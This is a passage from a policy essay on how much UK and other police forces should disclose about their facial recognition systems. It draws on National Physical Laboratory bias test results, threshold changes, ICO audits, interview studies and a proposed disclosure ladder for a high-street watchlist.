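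The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results. As in the Corsight test, the testers mixed photographs of 401 volunteers, from agencies for actors and extras and the police cadets, with about 180,000 custody images. They ran 3,513 searches for people who were in this collection and 3,914 for people who were not. In a search for someone who is not in the collection, any face that scores above the threshold is a false result.

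| Threshold | Right person found | False results, everyone | False results, Black women | False results, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

A false result puts at risk the person whose old custody photograph comes up, usually someone of the same sex and ethnicity as the suspect. How often that happens to each group also depends on whom the police search for. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the people wrongly placed at the top of the list. When the testers adjusted the searches to match arrest figures, Black women's share fell to 9%, still far more than their share of arrests, which was about 1%.

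Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed the change within weeks. We can't tell how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of the correct matches, but the test used mostly clear photographs, and stills from security cameras are often unclear.

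On 5 December 2025, a day after the results came out, the ICO issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*. The regulator complained that it had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, concluded that the police had been using the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

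The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists which threshold the police were using. But the Home Office had announced that, at the police's setting, the software found the right person in over 99% of test searches for people who were in the database. In the table, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. If so, at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who wasn't in the database returned somebody else. The refusal kept the exact error rates from the public, but anyone could still work out the approximate setting.

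The department did publish the software's name and version, and that proved useful. Biometric Update pointed out that the police were running version 5.5 although the supplier, Cognitec, had already released version 5.9. Cognitec said its upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. The Home Office has since chosen software from another company, Idemia, to replace Cognitec's.

### Wrongful arrests and missing records

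In the United States, police have arrested innocent people, most of them Black, after false matches. *Typology of transparency as best practice* (Bernot, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of a woman who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly accused her of carjacking.

Big Brother Watch lists two British cases: Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours, and a roofer from Harlesden, London, who was taken to court. British police forces told their national council that they knew of no wrongful arrests from searches of the Police National Database up to November 2025. The police inspectorate later looked into this and couldn't establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

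Police forces keep poor records of their face searches. They are supposed to check at least 1% of them. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that two forces in England and Wales had checked the required number and ten had checked more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who couldn't open the database, and 22 had submitted an incomplete return or none. Disclosure can't fix this, because forces can't release records they never made.

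The ICO's own audits found similar gaps. By August 2026 the regulator had published five, including one covering both South Wales and Gwent police, and it planned to audit the Metropolitan Police later that year. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* reports that forces generally had a documented legal basis and did better with live cameras than with searches after an incident. But it calls for urgent work on senior oversight, staff training, record-keeping, the sources of images, and checks for accuracy and bias. Greater Manchester Police received "limited" assurance, the second-lowest rating, for its searches after incidents because it had no policy for using the national database. The forces accepted 93 of the 107 recommendations in full and the other 14 in part, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*.

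### What different people need to know

In *Transparency of Facial Recognition Technology and Trade Secrets*, Matulionyte asked how much each group needs to know. She interviewed 32 police officers, officials, campaigners, lawyers and technical experts in Europe, the United States and the Asia-Pacific region between October 2021 and March 2022.

She concluded that people who may be scanned need fairly little technical detail. They should know where, when and why the police use the system, how accurate it is, what safeguards apply and how to complain. Someone the police stop by mistake should also learn why the mistake happened, but does not need to know how the algorithm works. Officers who operate the system need to know its limits and accuracy in different settings, and would benefit from seeing which stored photographs it found similar.

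Auditors and expert witnesses need much more, including the model's parameters, its training data and how its developers tested it. Police forces that buy the software and campaigners who scrutinise it need an amount in between, depending on their expertise. A force without specialists may only want to know whether an independent body has tested the product, while a research group might want the parameters.

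The public's priorities fit the first of these conclusions, since none of them requires publishing the design of a neural network. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes a survey in which people's main concerns for regulating police use were accuracy (53%), officer training (35%) and safeguards against bias (33%).

But an individual can quickly need more information once something goes wrong. Matulionyte argues that ordinary people lack the knowledge to interpret technical information, yet they can hire or find somebody who has it, as Ed Bridges did when he took South Wales Police to court. Many police officers lack even the basic facts. Biometric Update reports that a match does not count as legal evidence of identity, and that roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this.

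Bernot and colleagues interviewed 30 experts in Australia from technology, policy and universities between April 2022 and March 2023, and sorted what people mean by "transparency" into five kinds. The last column of the table roughly compares these with the disclosure ladder.

| Kind | What it covers | Nearest rungs |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The model's design, training data and preprocessing | 5 |
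| Functional | Error rates, differences between groups, system architecture | 3 and 5 |
| Procedural | Legal basis, who is responsible, audits and risk assessments | 1 and 4 |
| Public | Where and why the system is used, how long data is kept, people's rights | 1 |
| Contextual | Why this use suits this place, and whom the operator consulted | 1, or none |

Most of this information is about the organisation that uses the software. A police force could fully explain its legal basis, its purpose and its consultation without describing the model.

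One interviewee had helped design the face recognition system at Australia's border, and its gates regularly stopped him while letting his family through. He could guess why, but he couldn't say whether it was discrimination. A traveller sees only his own result, so only measurements across many people can reveal bias. Australia has no official figures on how well these systems recognise First Nations people. A government employee said officials relied on anecdotal reports, partly because the country hadn't kept suitable images for testing.

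Interviewees in both studies said little about attacks on the model. In Australia, they mostly used "security" to mean protecting stored data and the supply chain. One company had X-rayed imported parts and found a surveillance device hidden in a plastic casing. Matulionyte writes about commercial secrecy and mentions public security only in a footnote, as another reason a government might refuse to disclose something.

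This is only weak evidence that practitioners aren't worried about disguises. Neither study was designed to investigate them, and Bernot and colleagues had trouble recruiting police and industry participants. Bernot and colleagues also concentrated on searches of many faces, so their interviews reveal little about passport gates. The two studies do suggest that people who want transparency mostly ask for things an attacker wouldn't need.

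### Publishing independent tests

An independent tester can use access that would be risky to give to everyone and produce figures that are safe to publish. To test a search system, the tester needs to submit thousands of images and see the scores, but the public needs only the error rates.

NIST publishes its method, which anyone with suitable photographs and access to a system can follow. The tester fills a database with photographs, searches it for P people who aren't in it, and calculates

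false positive rate = number of searches that return anyone at or above the threshold / P

The National Physical Laboratory used the same measure. Neither the method nor the result would help an attacker calculate a pattern.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, objected to relying on an earlier test of the Metropolitan Police's software. He told a parliamentary committee that it was "a snapshot of a single version of a single system", as Biometric Update reported. His objection is sound, as two results for Corsight's software show. At a threshold of 55, the laboratory found that the software recognised about 89% of listed volunteers. An evaluation of Essex Police's system, which also uses Corsight's software, found a rate of 50.7% at the same threshold, according to Biometric Update. Differences in cameras, crowds or software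 versions could explain the gap.

Testers can answer much of the objection by repeating the test whenever the software changes and publishing the version, threshold and conditions each time. Testing in the places where the police use the system would also help. But error rates for ordinary passers-by don't measure how well the system resists attacks. A laboratory would have to measure that by attacking the system, then report the success rate and keep the patterns it used secret.

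### Confidential audits

An auditor can read documents that a police force wouldn't want to publish, such as the supplier's specification or the rota for staffing the cameras. Matulionyte sees little conflict with trade secrets here, because auditors normally have to keep what they learn confidential.

The public has to trust an auditor it can't check, and an auditor that relies on what the audited organisations choose to mention can miss the most important fact. Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* reports that the ICO agreed the scope of its first audit with the forces concerned and then published an executive summary. The ICO was "encouraged" by what it found. That was in August 2025, nearly a year after police chiefs had learned about the bias in the national database and about three months before the ICO did.

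The ICO could reply that the forces took part voluntarily, that it has published a summary of every completed audit, and that naming common failings lets other forces correct them. Publishing the scope and the auditor's methods would let outsiders see what nobody had examined. A legal duty on forces to hand over every accuracy or bias test they hold would address the 2025 failure more directly, and neither measure would help an attacker.

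The data protection auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations. That can show whether a force checks its software for bias, but it would take a security test to find out whether patterned glasses would fool the software.

### Disclosure in court

In the United States, a judge can issue a "protective order" that lets the defence's expert see technical material but forbids the expert to pass it on. Matulionyte cites an Australian law that lets courts suppress information to protect the proper administration of justice.

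She treats the conflict between trade secrets and fair trials as largely solved by such rules. But she also cites *State v. Loomis*, in which an American court denied a defendant access to the parameters of software that had assessed his risk of reoffending. Courts can order secrets disclosed while still protecting them, but they don't always do so. A defendant must also know that the police used face recognition before he can ask about it.

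If an expert examining the software under a protective order finds a serious flaw, the next defendant's lawyers may have to start again because the finding is confidential. A judge could reduce this problem by sealing the technical details and publishing the conclusion, for instance that the software's error rate was higher than the police had claimed.

### Reporting a weakness

Someone who discovers a way to fool the system needs a safe way to report it to the people who can fix it. With software, the finder usually tells the supplier privately, the two agree on a publication date, and the supplier repairs the flaw before then. The supplier can then warn its customers before attackers find out.

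Critics worry that a supplier will suppress a report of a weakness. A fixed publication date puts pressure on the supplier, but it might have to allow time to retrain and test the face recognition model, which may take months. In the meantime, the police force could add a guard or stop using the system for the riskiest tasks. When the date arrives, whoever found the weakness can describe it and publish its measured effect without including a working attack pattern.

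Employees have less protection than outside researchers. Matulionyte explains that in common-law countries someone sued for revealing a trade secret can argue that disclosure was in the public interest. But courts disagree on how widely this defence applies, and it is more likely to succeed if the employee told the authorities rather than a campaign group. The defence also doesn't give anyone a right to obtain information. Forces and suppliers could remove some uncertainty by naming a regulator that staff may report to.

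Police chiefs handled the bias finding a little like a private report of a security flaw. A tester told the people who could change the setting, but nobody had set a deadline for telling the regulator and the public.

### One decision: a police watchlist

Suppose a British police force scans faces on a high street and compares them with a list of wanted people, using software bought from a company with other customers. The main threat is evasion. The decisions below are judgements based on the evidence about attacks and on what each group needs. Some would need to be more cautious for a passport gate, where impersonation matters more.

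| Rung | Who needs it | What it adds for an evader | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Use, place and purpose | Anyone who may be scanned | He can avoid the street | Publish |
| 2. Vendor and version | Researchers, journalists, other buyers | Little, unless he can rent the same model | Publish |
| 3. Accuracy by group | Public, officers, regulators | An idea of his chances, but no help with a disguise | Publish with the test conditions |
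| 4. Threshold and operating rules | Public, officers, regulators, courts | Little from the threshold; possibly a lot from gaps in staffing | Publish, except for the gaps |
| 5. Architecture, preprocessing and training data | Auditors, testers, expert witnesses, expert buyers | Little from an outline; possibly a lot from the exact design | Publish an outline and share the rest in confidence |
| 6. Explanations of single matches | The person stopped, officers, courts | Little from one; more from many | Give to the people concerned |
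| 7. Ability to submit test images | Independent testers | Potentially a lot | Allow only under supervision |
| 8. Code and weights | Security testers, occasionally expert witnesses | Usually the most | Withhold, with inspection in confidence |

Publishing the place and time of a police face recognition operation can help a wanted person avoid it, though they can also turn round when they see the signs and the van. Everyone else has a legitimate interest in knowing when the police scan their faces. If the force has evidence that advance notice would defeat a particular operation, it could publish the general area beforehand and the exact place afterwards.

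An attacker might rent the same model, so the force's contract should either require a private version or limit the scores that other customers can see. The force can then name the product and version fairly safely, so that outsiders can find the relevant tests. It should not publish a list of the software versions running on its servers or any unrepaired security flaws in them, because a hacker could use that to break in.

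A police force should publish how often its system misses listed people as well as how often it matches the wrong people. Essex Police reported one false match in 383,000 scans, according to Biometric Update, but in the evaluation its software also missed about half of the people it was meant to find. Residents and councillors need the miss rate to judge whether the system is worth its cost and intrusion. Publishing it might encourage a wanted person, but it wouldn't show them how to avoid being recognised.

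Police can publish the threshold for live cameras, as several British forces already do. South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police both give 0.64, according to Biometric Update, while Suffolk and Essex give 0.55 for a different algorithm. Forces should publish the product's name and test results alongside the number. PoliticsHome reports that Suffolk also explains when it might lower the threshold, for example to find suspects straight after a terrorist attack. Innocent passers-by have more reason than attackers to want to know about a lower threshold. The force could publish every such change, with the reason, once the operation is over.

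The operating rules need more careful editing before publication. The public should know who may go on the watchlist, how long the force keeps images and that an officer reviews each alert. A document that reveals which camera nobody monitors after midnight should stay confidential until the force fixes the problem. Auditors should still see that document, because the gap may also mean that officers stop innocent people without a proper check.

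The supplier could reasonably describe the model's design to the public as "a convolutional neural network trained on photographs of several million people", if that were true. The exact architecture, the name of any public model the supplier started from and the preprocessing steps should go to testers and auditors under a confidentiality agreement. Campaign groups with technical expertise are the hardest case. Matulionyte found a conflict between their need for information and the supplier's secrets, which existing law doesn't resolve. One compromise would be to let these groups propose tests to an independent laboratory, which would run them and publish the results.

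The police should tell a person stopped by mistake that the system flagged them, what the match score and threshold were, and what the officer did next. They should be more cautious about releasing the watchlist photograph, because it usually shows somebody else, though a court or a complaints investigator may need to see it. The police should give these explanations case by case and not through a website that explains any photograph a visitor uploads, because that would let anyone test photographs on the system.

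Testers need that access, and the force can write it into the contract. The force could let an approved laboratory submit a large set of images, including attacks, while logging the queries and keeping the detailed scores private. The laboratory would publish the overall success rates. Other researchers could apply to use the same facility.

Few people outside the supplier need the weights. A security tester may need them to measure the worst case, and an expert witness might in an unusual trial. Even trusted recipients add to the risk. If each of ten organisations had an independent 1% chance of leaking its copy, the chance of at least one leak would be

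1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

Letting testers examine the model on the supplier's computers would be safer than sending out ten copies. The force may never have the weights, so it should secure this access for testers before signing the contract.

The watchlist should stay secret too, because a wanted person could use it to find out whether they need a disguise. It isn't on the disclosure ladder because it describes people, not the model. The force can publish how many people are on the list, in total and for each reason, such as an outstanding warrant or a missing-person report, without naming anyone.
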